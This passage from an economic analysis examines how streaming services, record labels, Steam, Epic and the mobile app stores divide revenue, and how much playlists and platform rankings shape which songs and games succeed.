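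Sony's 2011 contract with Spotify, which The Verge published in 2015, provided for advances of up to $42.5 million over three years. It also contained a most-favoured-nation clause, which let Sony claim any better terms that Spotify gave another label. Such a clause makes it hard for a service to reward one label for accepting less promotion or a lower rate, because the service may have to give other labels the same improvement.

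The majors could insist on such terms because a service can't do without any one of them. The Copyright Royalty Board, the panel of American judges that sets royalty rates for internet radio, concluded that services where listeners choose the songs "must have" each major's catalogue to survive.

Licensing to every service also protects the majors from depending on one. In 2024 more than 750 million people used paid subscription accounts, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, and 263 million of them, about 35%, used Spotify. Nearly two decades after Spotify launched, no single service has won the market. The main services offer almost the same songs, so a smaller one doesn't fall behind on catalogue, and the labels have no reason to help Spotify gain a bigger lead over Apple, Amazon or Google.

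Some evidence suggests that the major labels' hold is weaker than it looks. In an earlier royalty case, the internet radio service Pandora found in an experiment that it could play less of any one major's music without a significant negative reaction from listeners. However, Pandora's users can't choose particular songs, whereas a Spotify subscriber who searches for a missing album will notice, so a service can steer what plays next much more easily than it can drop a label.

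### Majors and independents

Steering may already be helping Spotify, since its playlists have leaned towards independent music, which most people in the industry believe is cheaper to license. But this can explain only a limited part of any gain in margin. If a service keeps five percentage points more of the revenue from independents' songs than from majors' songs, 28% of all streams would have to move from majors to independents to raise its gross margin by 1.4 points. No shift close to that size happened between early 2025 and early 2026.

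Spotify says independent artists and labels generated about half of its 2025 royalties. The majors and their distribution companies delivered only 3.8% of new tracks in 2025, down from 8% in 2024. But among tracks with 100 million to 500 million American streams, independents had only about 5% of the streaming in the first 21 weeks of 2026, according to Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026), although their share was growing among moderately popular tracks.

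Part of the gap between a half and 5% comes from how the majors' share is defined. Luminate sorts tracks by who distributes them, so a label that owns its recordings but uses The Orchard, Sony's distributor, counts as a major. One artist can affect the result, and Luminate notes that the country singer Morgan Wallen's catalogue moved from independent to major distribution in 2024. Counting by ownership makes the majors look weaker and misses the fees they earn from other people's recordings, which counting by distribution picks up.

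On either definition the majors' share is below the 93% they had in 1990, which counts against the catalogue view if that view is about the majors specifically. The view holds up better if it is about whoever owns songs that people already like. American streams of music released in the previous 18 months fell by 1.6% in 2025 while total streams rose by 4.6%, so older music accounted for all of the growth, and new music was only about 24% of listening. Most of the money also goes to tracks far less popular than the biggest hits. Tracks with between 1 million and 50 million streams took 49.4% of global listening in 2025. There were 541,000 of them, compared with 29 that passed a billion, and owning a few thousand such tracks is a steadier business than owning one hit.

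### Paying by share of streams

Spotify and most other services divide royalty money by share of all streams, which is called pro-rata payment. The alternative is user-centric payment, which divides each subscriber's money among the artists that subscriber played. SoundCloud introduced a version of it in 2021.

Suppose a service has two subscribers who each pay $10, and it puts $7 of each payment into the royalty pool. In a month, Ana plays a rapper 900 times and Ben plays a jazz trio 100 times. A third subscriber, Cal, also pays $10 and leaves a computer running that plays Cal's own recordings 9,000 times.

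| | Streams | Pro-rata, Ana and Ben only | User-centric, Ana and Ben only | Pro-rata, with Cal | User-centric, with Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapper | 900 | $12.60 | $7.00 | $1.89 | $7.00 |
| Jazz trio | 100 | $1.40 | $7.00 | $0.21 | $7.00 |
| Cal's recordings | 9,000 | | | $18.90 | $7.00 |

Under pro-rata payment, $5.60 of Ben's $7 goes to a rapper he has never played. The method favours artists whose fans listen a lot, and user-centric payment would move money towards artists whose fans listen less. Even a famous singer whose older fans play a few songs a week could gain as much as the jazz trio does.

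Spam is profitable for Cal under pro-rata payment. Cal spends $10 and gets back $18.90, of which $12.60 comes from the money that Ana and Ben paid. Under user-centric payment, Cal would get back $7 and lose $3 on every account. Services that use pro-rata payment have to find and remove people like Cal, and cheap AI-made tracks give such people more to upload.

The service keeps $9 from the three subscribers under either method. A musician could lose most of their income because of the payment formula, even if the take rate stayed the same.

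### The 1,000-stream threshold

Since early 2024 Spotify has paid royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in 12 months. It said that these tracks already had 99.5% of streams, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026), and that the money from the rest would go back into the royalty pool.

Luminate's counts, which cover all audio services, suggest that Spotify's 99.5% is plausible. About 224 million tracks had 1,000 streams or fewer in 2025. Even if every one of them had reached the top of its band (10, 100 or 1,000 streams), together they would have had about 48 billion streams, or 0.9% of the year's 5.1 trillion. The rule therefore excludes nearly nine-tenths of tracks but less than 1% of listening.

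The sums are also small. Half a percent of $11 billion is $55 million, and a track that just misses the threshold loses a few dollars a year. The effect on spam is probably greater, because Cal can no longer earn money by spreading 9,000 fake streams over 100 tracks, and one track with thousands of plays from one account is easier to spot.

Deezer, a smaller French service, went further in a scheme it launched with Universal and Warner. It gives a double boost in royalties to artists with at least 1,000 streams a month from 500 different listeners. Because the royalty pool is fixed, the extra money comes from everyone below that threshold. Believe, which owns the distributor TuneCore and depends on newer artists, objected that such models are "centered around taking compensation from rising artists". Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, credits these models with holding back a mass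 of irrelevant uploads.

Spotify's threshold involves too little money to explain who got rich from streaming, but Spotify adopted it after Universal had pressed for this kind of rule. That fits the view that gains go to whoever writes the rules, except that here the biggest supplier helped write them while the smallest ones had no say.

### How many artists reach each income level

Spotify publishes yearly counts of artists by how much their music generates on its service. Moderelli (2026), in *Spotify Announce Record-Breaking Royalty Payouts in 2026 Loud & Clear Report*, reports that the number of artists generating more than $10 million rose from one in 2015 to 80 in 2025. More than 13,800 artists generated at least $100,000 in 2025, nearly 1,400 more than in 2024. The 100,000th-highest earner generated over $7,300, up from about $350 in 2015, according to MusicRadar.

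Spotify grew from about 15 million subscribers around the start of 2015 to 290 million at the end of 2025, a nineteenfold rise. The twentyfold rise for the 100,000th-ranked artist is roughly in line with that growth, so the figures don't show that income on Spotify has become more equal. Some of the money also replaced what the same artists used to earn from downloads and discs.

These amounts are what Spotify pays rights holders, not what artists receive, and they cover songwriting as well as recordings, according to Awesomeitv's *Spotify Loud & Clear 2026*. If $100,000 were split as the CMA found for British streaming, about $78,000 would go to the recording. An artist on the majors' average 26% royalty would get about $20,000 of that, and might see none of it until the label had recouped its advance. A musician who owns the recordings would keep most of the $78,000, so artists on the same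 line of Spotify's table can earn anything from a part-time wage to a living.

The number of artists at each income level also means little without the number who tried. Spotify's income table omits that number, but the track count allows a rough estimate. If uploaders averaged 50 tracks each, a generous assumption, 253 million tracks would imply about 5 million uploaders. The 100,000 who generated at least $7,300 would be 2% of uploaders, and the 13,800 who generated $100,000 would be under 0.3%. If uploaders averaged fewer tracks, these percentages would be lower.

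Waldfogel's view depends on listeners getting better music and some newcomers succeeding, so it can hold even if those odds are poor. Independents receive half of Spotify's royalties, which is decent evidence that some newcomers do succeed. It would be better evidence if we knew how many of those artists had started without a label, since the independent half also includes long-established companies.

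### What the contracts would show

The most important missing evidence is the licences, which the services and labels keep confidential. If the majors' share of the revenue from their own songs has held steady since 2020, Spotify's rising margin must come from cheaper independent music, from podcasts and audiobooks, or from spreading its delivery costs over more revenue. If the majors' share has fallen, the case for the aggregator view is much stronger, because Spotify would be keeping more of the revenue even from three suppliers it can't do without. Spotify's accounts don't show which is true, because they combine music royalties with the cost of podcasts and audiobooks.

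It would also help to know how much of the licence money is still guaranteed. A label with large minimum payments can report stable income for years while its share of listening shrinks, so a cut in those minimums at the next renewal would be an early sign that it had lost bargaining power. For artists, the royalty rate in recent contracts would be more useful than the 26% average, which mixes new deals with much older ones. Musicians who can reach every streaming service through a cheap distributor have less reason to accept an old-style contract. If new rates are much higher, performers have gained more from cheap distribution than the average suggests.

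## Who got the money in video games

Steam is a better test than Spotify of Thompson's view that aggregators capture the value, because three large suppliers limit what a music service can keep, and PC games have no comparable suppliers.

### From hand-picked games to 30,000 a year

Valve opened Steam in 2003 and at first chose which outside games to sell. In 2012 only 352 games came out there, according to GaugeDB's *How many games are released on Steam each year?* That year Valve launched Greenlight, which let customers vote on games. In 2018, the first full year of Steam Direct and its $100 fee, about 8,000 games came out. SteamDB, an independent site that tracks the store, counted 1,711 new games in 2014, 9,625 in 2020, 21,167 in 2025 and 30,527 in 2026 by 4 December, according to Indie Tooling's *Steam passed 30,000 new games this year. Most of them won't matter* (2026).

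Easier entry explains the early growth better than the recent growth. Valve has charged the same $100 fee since 2017, and releases dipped in 2019. Since then, people have become able to make games faster. Developers disclosed AI use in over half of the 5,253 games released in November 2026, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026).

Valve doesn't publish Steam's revenue, so analysts estimate it. Alinea Analytics' *Steam is having another record year for revenue* (2026) puts it at about $5.5 billion in 2017 and roughly $20 billion in 2025. Cutscene's *Selon Alinea, GTA 6 a fait reculer les recettes de Steam* (2026) reports later Alinea estimates of $19.93 billion for 2025 and $19.86 billion for the first eleven months of 2026. The table divides each year's revenue by the number of new games. Its 2022 revenue figure comes from Game World Observer (2025), and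 its first two release counts come from GaugeDB, whose counts differ slightly from SteamDB's.

| | 2017 | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New games | 6,267 | 11,756 | 21,167 | 30,527 |
| Steam's gross revenue | $5.5 billion | $12 billion | $19.9 billion | $19.9 billion |
| Revenue per new game | $880,000 | $1,020,000 | $940,000 | $650,000 |

The bottom row shows that spending kept up with releases until 2025. If a content flood means that the number of works grows much faster than spending, Steam's flood began only about a year ago. The row doesn't show what a new game earns, because older games take most of the money.

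Valve earns very little from the extra submissions themselves. The fees for 21,167 games come to $2.1 million, and Valve eventually returns some of that. The volume has also slowed reviews, which Valve aims to finish within three to five working days. The wait has reached 12, and Cutscene says several studios have had to postpone their launches. Valve has also cancelled the February 2027 edition of Next Fest, its festival of free demos, because of the number of games. It gains from a larger catalogue mainly when one of the new games becomes a hit.

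### What Valve keeps

Valve lowered its fees on high-earning games in late 2018 (Segarra, 2018, *New Valve Agreement Gives Developers a Bigger Share of Profits*). It still takes 30% of the first $10 million that a game earns, but now takes 25% of the next $40 million and 20% of everything above that. Valve takes $23 million from a game that earns $100 million and $300,000 from one that earns $1 million.

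Valve explained the change by saying that successful games and their audiences make the whole network more valuable. Several big publishers were trying out their own stores at the time, so Valve may also have wanted to keep them.

Valve says developers received 76% of the revenue from other companies' games on Steam in 2025, leaving Valve an average of 24%. Carless (2026), whose firm GameDiscoverCo estimates sales for every game on Steam, tried to reconstruct that figure in *Revealed*. He puts total revenue for 2025 at $16.9 billion, about $3 billion below Alinea's estimate, with $14.98 billion of it from other companies' games. Valve charged 20% on more than half of that $14.98 billion and 30% on only $3.5 billion, although most developers pay the 30% rate. Its commission came to about $3.54 billion, nearly $1 billion less than a flat 30% would have raised.

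Valve's average fee fell from 30% to 24% with no court order, but the whole reduction went to owners of games that had already earned $10 million. Small studios pay what they paid before, so the drop is weak evidence against the aggregator view. Carless estimates that abolishing the 30% rate would cost Valve $130 million a year, though 5% of $3.5 billion is about $175 million. Either sum is small beside the roughly $5.5 billion that Valve takes from commissions and its own games, such as Counter-Strike 2. Valve can afford the cut and hasn't made it, which suggests that small studios have very little bargaining power.

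Valve doesn't raise the real cost of selling on Steam through advertising. Its staff told developers in a March 2026 talk that Steam carries no ads and that Valve doesn't charge to feature games (Carless, 2026, *What Steam's 2026 biz update tells us about the ecosystem*).

Steam takes a larger share of a game's price than shops did in the boxed era, except on the biggest hits, and it doesn't have a shop's rent and staff to pay for. Trade estimates usually put the shop's share of a new game at a fifth to a quarter of the price, or $12 to $15 on a $60 game, while Steam's 30% would be $18. But the publisher of a boxed game also had to pay for discs, shipping and unsold copies, and on a console it owed the console maker a royalty. A PC publisher probably keeps more of each sale today than it did then. In music, streaming services take a smaller share than the shops and their suppliers did.

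### A store that charges 12%

In December 2018 Epic Games opened a rival PC store with a 12% fee. Since June 2025 it has charged nothing on the first $1 million that each product earns in a year. A studio whose game makes $1 million a year would pay Valve $300,000 and Epic nothing.

Players spent $400 million on other companies' PC games in Epic's store in 2025, up 57% from the year before, according to Epic Games (2026). That is about 2.7% of Carless's estimate for the same kind of spending on Steam. The $400 million is an undercount because it excludes purchases that developers process themselves, and games with their own payment systems made up 35% of the hours people spent on other companies' games. If those games also made up 35% of spending, the total would be about $615 million, still only about 4% of the Steam estimate.

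Epic has spent heavily to attract users as well as developers. It gave away 100 games in 2025, and players claimed 662 million copies, or more than eight for each of the 78 million people who used the store in December. Former employees say many players collect the free games and then go back to Steam to play and spend, according to TechSpot. Epic's own figures show that giving a game away also promoted it on Steam, raising the number of people playing it there by 40% while the offer lasted.

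If Valve's contracts forbid lower prices elsewhere, as the plaintiffs in the American lawsuit allege, then Epic's 12% commission has never been fairly tested. Even without such a rule, players have reasons to stay on Steam. TechSpot lists frequent sales, regional prices and dependable access to games bought long ago, and using a second store splits a player's library.

Players will go outside Steam for a game they want badly enough, but they don't necessarily buy other things in the same store. PC players spent $1.16 billion in Epic's store in 2025, about $760 million of it on Epic's own games, including Fortnite, which isn't on Steam. Large publishers that set up their own stores were mostly less successful, and Alinea Analytics counts their return to Steam among the reasons for Steam's growth.

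The owner of a big enough hit can do without Steam. Grand Theft Auto VI came out on 19 November 2026 for the PlayStation and Xbox only, and Alinea estimates that it took in $4.7 billion in its first week, nearly a quarter of what Steam grossed in all of 2025. Steam's revenue in November 2026 was 2.7% lower than a year earlier. Alinea attributes the drop to the game, because many of the PC's biggest spenders also own a console, though a one-month drop could have other causes.

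### Mobile games and the price of being found

Most mobile games are free to download and earn their money from a minority of players who buy things inside the game. To attract players, a publisher therefore often has to pay a social network, another game or the app store itself for advertisements, and it can work out what each new player cost.

Suppose a game's average player eventually spends $5. The store takes 30%, which leaves $3.50. If advertising costs $3 for each new player, the publisher has 50 cents left to cover development and profit. The store and the advertising sellers together take 90% of the money, although the store's official commission is 30%.

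If the store halved its fee, $4.25 would be left before advertising. If only one publisher got the lower rate, its margin would rise from 50 cents to $1.25. But rival publishers have the same extra 75 cents to spend, and advertising space usually goes to the highest bidder. If they bid the cost of a new player up to $3.75, the margin returns to 50 cents and the sellers of advertising get the whole saving. Apple and Google both sell advertising in their own stores, so they could recover some of the lost fees from ads. Publishers seldom reveal what they pay for each player, so it is hard to say how often the whole saving goes to advertising.

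After Epic sued them, Apple and Google lowered their fee to 15% on a developer's first $1 million of annual earnings. This discount goes to small developers, whereas Valve's goes to large ones. The table shows the fees a developer would owe in a game's first year if it sold nothing else. The figures for the mobile stores use 15% on the first $1 million and 30% above that, and leave out later cuts in Europe and Japan and on the Play Store.

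| Revenue in first year | Steam | Epic Games Store | Mobile stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $150,000 (30%) | Nothing | $75,000 (15%) |
| $5 million | $1.5 million (30%) | $480,000 (10%) | $1.35 million (27%) |
| $100 million | $23 million (23%) | $11.9 million (12%) | $29.9 million (30%) |

Valve needs the biggest games more than Apple and Google do, because publishers can move a PC game to another store, while iPhone games could for a long time be sold only through Apple's. The discount for small developers cost Apple and Google little, since most of their store revenue comes from large ones. Carless notes that mobile revenue is much more top-heavy than Steam's.

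### How unevenly games sell

A small share of games earns most of the revenue on Steam. In August 2026, the game-search site We Love It published estimates of the lifetime revenue of 99,206 paid games. One of the researchers, Ichiro Lambe, had worked on game discovery at Valve. The top 1% of games earned about 84.5% of the money, according to GamesRadar+'s *Behold, "the whole story of Steam's economy in one picture"*. WN Hub's *The median revenue of games on Steam has been declining* (2026) gives the shares of the top 5% and 10%, and Automaton's *Study of best-selling genres on Steam* gives the total, $129.8 billion. These figures imply the averages below.

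| | Games | Share of revenue | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 992 | 84.5% | $111 million |
| Next 4% | 3,968 | 12.4% | $4 million |
| Next 5% | 4,960 | 1.9% | $500,000 |
| Other 90% | 89,286 | 1.2% | $17,000 |

Even the last figure flatters most games, since half of all those in the study earned less than $3,558.

Steam shows how many user reviews a game has but not how many copies it has sold. The researchers therefore estimated each game's revenue by multiplying its reviews by 35, their guess at the number of sales per review, and then by its current price. A $10 game with 200 reviews is estimated to have sold 7,000 copies for $70,000. Their cautious multiplier of 20 gives $40,000, and their generous one of 50 gives $100,000. None of these estimates accounts for discounts or past price changes, and a large share of copies on Steam sell at a discount.

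The sales-per-review multiplier doesn't affect the top 1%'s share if it is the same for every game, but it does if hits and flops differ. If each review stood for 20 sales of a top game but 50 of any other, the top 1%'s share would be about 69%, and with the numbers reversed it would be about 93%. So the 84.5% is less precise than it looks, but revenue is very concentrated either way. The study also leaves out free-to-play games such as Counter-Strike 2, and including them would probably make revenue even more concentrated.

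Estimates of median revenue per game are much less reliable. According to WN Hub, the median has fallen for 12 release years in a row. It was around $15,000 for games released in 2016 and $1,728 for those released in 2026. The older games have had ten years to earn and the newest at most eight months, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if the 2026 games had made only a quarter of what they eventually will, their median would end up around $6,900. But for a $5 game, $1,728 amounts to about ten reviews. A separate estimate, in WN Hub (2026), puts the median for games released in the first half of 2026 at $196. Those games made over $1.9 billion in total, or about $160,000 on average.

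The mix of games has also changed. Valve studied its new releases after 2019 and counted only each game's first two weeks of earnings, so that games released earlier in the year had no advantage. Steamworks' *Research notes* calls comparing medians across different admission policies "meaningless", because the typical game under one policy was nothing like the typical game under another. Suppose 4,000 games come out in a year, with median earnings of $15,000. If 4,000 similar games earn just as much ten years later, but another 16,000 earn under $1,000 each, the median falls below $1,000.

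Many games of the new kind exist. GamesRadar+ reports that an estimated 40% of the games released on Steam in 2025 had not made back their $100 fee by that October. VGC's *83% of Steam games released last month* (2026) reports that 83% of November's releases never had 10 people playing at once. That figure overstates the failure rate because Alinea's total of 11,127 releases includes demos and add-ons. Even if all 1,925 releases that did reach 10 players were full games, they would be 37% of the 5,253 games that SteamDB counted, so at least 63% of games fell short. VGC also reports that these games don't seem to be taking sales from others, though they do compete for attention.

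### Valve's count of successful games

In its March 2026 talk, Valve said that 5,863 games earned more than $100,000 on Steam in 2025. PC Gamer's *Valve says almost 6,000 games made over $100K on Steam last year* (2026) gives the 2020 figure as just over 3,000. This is firmer evidence than any estimate based on reviews because Valve has the real sales data. The number of games earning that much rose by about 95% in five years, while yearly releases rose by 120%.

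The number of games earning $100,000 in a year thus grew almost as fast as releases, but Valve counted games of any age, so a fairer comparison is with everything on the store. GaugeDB's yearly figures add up to about 42,000 games by the end of 2020 and 118,000 by the end of 2025. The share of these earning $100,000 in a year fell from about 7% to 5%. Inflation also made that amount easier to reach, since $100,000 in 2025 bought about what $80,000 had in 2020.

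Developers complained that the count did not show how new games were doing. Carless estimated that about 1,700 of the 5,863 came out in 2025, which was 8.5% of that year's releases. The year before, the figure was about 1,300, or 7%. If he is right, a new game's chance of reaching $100,000 in its first calendar year rose even though more games were released.

By late December 2025, however, 6.2% of that year's games had more than 500 reviews, compared with 7.2% of 2024's, according to 80 Level's *Steam Earned $16B+ in 2025* (2025). But the 2024 games had had an extra year to collect reviews. Neither comparison covers the much larger jump in releases in 2026.

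Waldfogel's argument needs only some of the extra attempts to succeed, so the number of successes is the better test of it. By that measure the argument holds up to 2025. In the first half of 2026, the top 5% of nearly 12,000 new games had each made at least $130,000, so about 600 had already passed $100,000. A developer deciding whether to give up a job has more reason to look at the odds of success.

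### Older games take a growing share

The clearest evidence of dilution in games is that new releases on Steam earned less in total even as their number rose steeply. Alinea estimates that games released that year brought in 29% of Steam's revenue in the first half of 2024, 27% in the first half of 2025 and 21% in the first half of 2026, with the rest going to older games. Steam's revenue grew by 14.5% between the last two periods, to $11.1 billion, so new games' revenue fell from about $2.6 billion to $2.3 billion.

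Time spent is even more skewed. Only 14% of the hours played on Steam in 2025 went to games released that year, and the typical user played four games, according to Spilled's *Steam Replay 2025* (2025). Alinea points out that a new game competes with a decade of proven hits sold at a fraction of their original price, and that a game from 2021 looks almost as good to most players as one from 2026. Publishers have also become better at timing discounts on old games.

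Some of this shift is less like a record label living off old songs than it sounds, because teams still add new material to many older games every few weeks, and any game released in December counts as old in January. The timing of a few big launches can also move a half-year's share by several points.

New games from existing series have an advantage over original ones. The 100 highest-earning new releases of 2026 had made about $2.4 billion by early September, according to Wilson (2026), in *Steam has reportedly generated over $15B so far in 2026*. Of those games, 63 belonged to no existing series, but they earned less than half of the revenue. Wilson's figures imply that these 63 games made about $18 million each on average, compared with about $34 million for the 37 sequels and spin-offs. Original games don't always come from new studios, either. The biggest of them, Crimson Desert, came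 from Pearl Abyss, an established Korean studio.

Some of the money also went to newcomers. Meccha Chameleon, a $6 game by a team of two, sold the most copies on Steam in the first half of 2026 and had grossed about $90 million by September.

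## How far platforms' recommendations decide which creators succeed

A newcomer may have a hit because the platform displayed it prominently, or because buyers found it without much help. Recommendations should change what people choose if aggregators capture the value by controlling discovery, but should mostly follow existing tastes if the value stays with the owners of hits. The best evidence comes from Spotify, because it publishes daily counts for its 200 most-streamed songs in each country, and researchers can match these counts to its playlists.

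### Separating the playlist from the song

Curators add songs they expect to do well, and Spotify tries songs on smaller playlists before promoting the promising ones to the big lists. So a song's success on a big playlist doesn't show that the playlist caused it. To measure the effect of playlists, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2021), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, looked for moments when a song's exposure changed suddenly but its appeal did not.

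A song's streams can change sharply when it joins or leaves a large playlist. In October 2017 Spotify's staff added Kane Brown's "What Ifs" to Today's Top Hits. The combined following of all the playlists carrying the song jumped from about 12 million to 29 million, and its daily American streams rose by roughly 100,000. Four weeks later the staff removed it, and it lost about 100,000 streams a day. The playlist probably caused the rise, because popularity normally builds gradually as people hear about a song. The drop after removal is further evidence, since streams wouldn't fall sharply as soon as a song left the list if curators were merely good at spotting songs that were about to take off.

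Being on Spotify's playlist Today's Top Hits added an average of about 260,000 streams a day worldwide, measured across all the songs that joined or left it. Songs stay on the list for about 74 days, so a place there brings 19.4 million extra streams, a little under a quarter of the 86 million that the average song on the list had. The extra streams are worth $77,000 if Spotify pays $3.97 per thousand. *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery*, an earlier version of the same work, put the value at $116,000 to $163,000 only because it assumed higher payments per stream.

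Some of that gain may not come from the playlist, because streams were already rising when songs joined. On RapCaviar, a hip-hop playlist, songs gained more than twice as much on joining as they lost on leaving. Listeners may have kept playing songs they discovered there, or the curators may have picked songs that were already becoming more popular.

The second method uses Spotify's Global Top 50, a playlist that no curator chooses. It automatically lists the most-streamed songs of a day or two earlier, so the 50th song gets on and the 51st doesn't, even though they are almost equally popular. Streams usually fall by just under 2% from one place on the chart to the next, but they fall by 6% from 50th to 51st. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that being on the list raises a song's streams by 4.7%, or about 3 million over a typical stay.

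Aguiar and Waldfogel's third method uses New Music Friday, a weekly list of 50 new songs that Spotify's staff rank separately for each country. Nearly 85% of the songs in first place later reached that country's top 200, compared with about 10% of those in 20th place. To find out how much of this was due to the curators' good judgement, they compared the same song in countries that had ranked it differently. A song in first place was still almost 50 percentage points more likely to reach the top 200 than if it had been in 50th, though the gap was more than 80 points before they controlled for the song. The advantage over 50th place was about 18 points in tenth place and 4 in 20th.

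National tastes could distort this comparison, but the results were similar for countries with a common language, with each country's domestic music excluded, and for artists who had released their first recording that year. The effect of ranking high on the list lasted 100 days, although songs stay on it for only seven.

| Playlist | Followers, end of 2017 | Extra streams for a song | Value at $3.97 per thousand |
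|---|---|---|---|
| Today's Top Hits | 18.5 million | 19.4 million | $77,000 |
| Global Top 50 | 11.5 million | 3 million | $12,000 |
| RapCaviar | 8.6 million | 10 million | $40,000 |
| ¡Viva Latino! | 6.9 million | 50.5 million | $201,000 |
| New Music Friday, first place in the US | 6.4 million (26 countries) | 14 million | $55,000 |

The ¡Viva Latino! figure is the least reliable. It is based on songs staying on the list for about 228 days, but stays in the data averaged 111 days, partly because some songs were still on the list when the data ended. With an average stay of 111 days, the gain would be about 25 million streams.

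### How much listening playlists explain

Most playlists are far less valuable than Spotify's top ones. UNSW BusinessThink's *How playlists shape music streaming revenue and demand* describes a study by Wlömert, Papies and van Heerde, who found 200,455 cases in which a song joined a single playlist and later left it. They compared each song's streams with those of a similar song that hadn't joined. Joining a playlist raised streams by 8.5% on average, and streams stayed about 4% higher after the song left. Songs gained 21.6% on the most-followed fifth of playlists, worth about $2,000 over 90 days, but nothing on the least-followed fifth.

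In the 2024 study of Spotify and the major labels, Aguiar and colleagues added up the effect of 3,267 new-music playlists. Each extra 1,000 playlist followers brought a song about 6.6 more streams a day. The average song in the global top 200 had 1.16 million daily streams and was on playlists with a combined 24 million followers, so playlists supplied about 160,000 of its daily streams, or 14%. The playlists' share rose from 12% in 2017 to 16% in early 2020.

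So most listening to the biggest songs didn't depend on these playlists, roughly as the superstar view predicts. But 16% is a minimum for Spotify's influence, because it leaves out personalised recommendations. It also comes only from hits, which account for about a tenth of Spotify's streams. Playlists could matter more to songs that few people would think to search for. In the UNSW study, songs with the least previous playlist exposure gained 14.6% from a listing, compared with 3.4% for the most widely exposed.

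Spotify's own playlists had about 80% of the followers of new-music playlists, and the company can also influence which playlists people follow. In *What Drives Demand for Playlists on Spotify?*, Pachali and Datta (2025) found that featuring a playlist on the app's search page raised its daily followers by 0.95%, about twice the 0.45% gain from adding a song by one of the major labels' biggest stars. These are estimates of short-term effects, based on more than 30,000 playlists from October 2019 to March 2020.

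### Whom the rankings favour

Independent labels worried that Spotify would favour the major labels, whose combined stake in the company was 18% in 2008 and about 6% by 2018. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel tested this in *Playlisting Favorites* (2021), using 5,736 songs from the top 20 places of New Music Friday lists in 2017. Curators presumably expect songs they put in the same place to do equally well. If major-label songs consistently get more streams than independent songs in the same place, the curators have been ranking independent songs higher than their prospects justify.

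Curators ranked independent songs about two places higher than their later streams warranted, and songs by women about 1.4 places higher. They behaved as if a stream of an independent song were worth 40% more than a stream of a major-label song. They would therefore rank an independent song expected to get 75,000 streams above a major-label song expected to get 100,000. Major labels can spend more on promotion elsewhere, which would also raise their songs' streams, but this did not appear to explain the result.

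*Independent music squashed out of streaming playlists and revenue*, a 2021 University of East Anglia news release, gives the opposite view, that independent artists get less than their fair share of places on the most popular playlists. Both claims can be true because they use different standards of fairness. In the 2024 data, major-label songs were about three times as likely as independent ones to reach a playlist with a million followers within a year, but more than 14 times as likely to enter the global top 200. Independents therefore get too few places if every song deserves the same chance, but more than their share if places should go to the songs that later succeed. Later success is an imperfect standard because it partly depends on promotion.

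Between 2017 and early 2020, the number of new independent songs added to playlists each week doubled to about 4,000, while the major labels' number stayed below 1,000. For every 1,000 more independent songs that curators tried, about 32 more reached a Spotify playlist with at least a million followers. This helps explain why the independents' share of new-music promotion rose from 38% to 55%. American radio had no such shift, and the majors kept about 90% of airplay among the top 100 songs. Spotify saves money by playing independent music, while radio stations do not, and Aguiar told the University of Zurich that this saving was a large part of Spotify's motive.

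From 2017 to 2023, the share of Spotify's royalties going to independent labels outside Merlin, an alliance of independents, doubled from 13% to 26%. Playlists probably explain only a small part of that. If playlists drive 16% of listening, a rise of 17 percentage points in independents' share of promotion raises their share of all listening by less than three points. The effect would be larger if listeners kept playing what they discovered, or if personalised recommendations shifted in a similar way, but Aguiar and colleagues say they can't measure the exact share that playlists explain.

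### Lower royalties in exchange for promotion

Spotify told journalists in 2015 that it was "absolutely against any kind of 'pay to playlist'", and it doesn't sell places on the playlists its staff compile, but it does sell other kinds of promotion. In 2019 it let labels pay for pop-up adverts that showed new releases to selected fans. In 2020 it announced Discovery Mode, which makes a song more likely to appear in personalised listening sessions, such as the tracks that play automatically when an album ends. The artist or label pays nothing in advance, but Spotify takes a 30% commission on the recording royalties from streams in those sessions.

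Suppose a song earns $100 a month from such sessions. Under Discovery Mode the same streams would earn $70, so the song would need about 43% more streams to break even. An artist who joins early could easily gain that many. But listeners' time is limited, and if every artist in a genre joins, none gets an advantage over the others. They all give up 30% of this income for no extra promotion, and any artist who leaves would fall behind. In 2021 two members of the US House Judiciary Committee, Jerrold Nadler and Hank Johnson, wrote to Spotify that the scheme might start a "race to the bottom".

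Spotify says that Discovery Mode doesn't guarantee that a song will be recommended, and that it only recommends songs it thinks people will want to hear. If listeners skip a song, Spotify stops pushing it. This limits the harm to listeners but doesn't resolve the complaint about royalties, since an algorithm can still pick whichever song costs Spotify less when people like several equally well. The commission raises Spotify's take rate on those streams without changing its standard terms, much as advertising fees do in an app store.

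### Cheap music for background listening

Spotify can also save money by filling playlists with cheaper music. The journalist Liz Pelly reported in *Harper's Magazine* in December 2024 that it had an internal programme called Perfect Fit Content. Production companies hired musicians to record background tracks, often under invented artist names, and licensed the tracks to Spotify on terms that improved its margins. Staff encouraged playlist editors to use them, and by 2023 more than 150 playlists, including Deep Focus and Deep Sleep, consisted almost entirely of these tracks.

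When Spotify faced similar accusations in 2017, it said that it had never created fake artists, that it owned no rights in the music and that it paid royalties on every track. Those statements contradict the simplest version of the charge, that Spotify pays itself, but not Pelly's main finding, because a service can license cheap recordings from someone else and still choose to promote them.

Lower-royalty tracks could save a service a lot of money even if few people notice them. If a service pays out 70 cents of each dollar on ordinary tracks and 50 cents on lower-royalty ones, and the latter account for 5% of streams, its gross margin rises by one percentage point. On Spotify's 2025 revenue of about €17 billion, that is €170 million. The payout rates and the 5% share are illustrative because the real figures are confidential. Other musicians earn less as a result, because royalties depend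 on each track's share of streams.

Raustiala and Sprigman (2019) argue in *The Second Digital Disruption* that streaming services learn so much about what people listen to that they can buy or produce works with less risk of failure. Universal's chief executive has complained about services guiding listeners towards music that is "less expensive for the platform to license". Guiding listeners this way works best when they don't care who made the music, and is much harder when they open the app to hear a particular singer.

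### Rankings in shops and search engines

Ershov's study of Google Play, where Google changed only its game categories, suggests that visibility affects sales even when the platform doesn't choose which games to promote. The study can't show how much featuring a particular game could help it.

Platforms can also use rankings to discipline sellers. *Playlisting Favorites* cites a 2020 study by Hunold and colleagues, which found that travel sites rank a hotel less favourably if it charges less elsewhere. This can discourage lower prices on other sites without a price parity rule in the site's contracts. If a game store did the same, a regulator would find it much harder to prove than a clause in a publisher's agreement.

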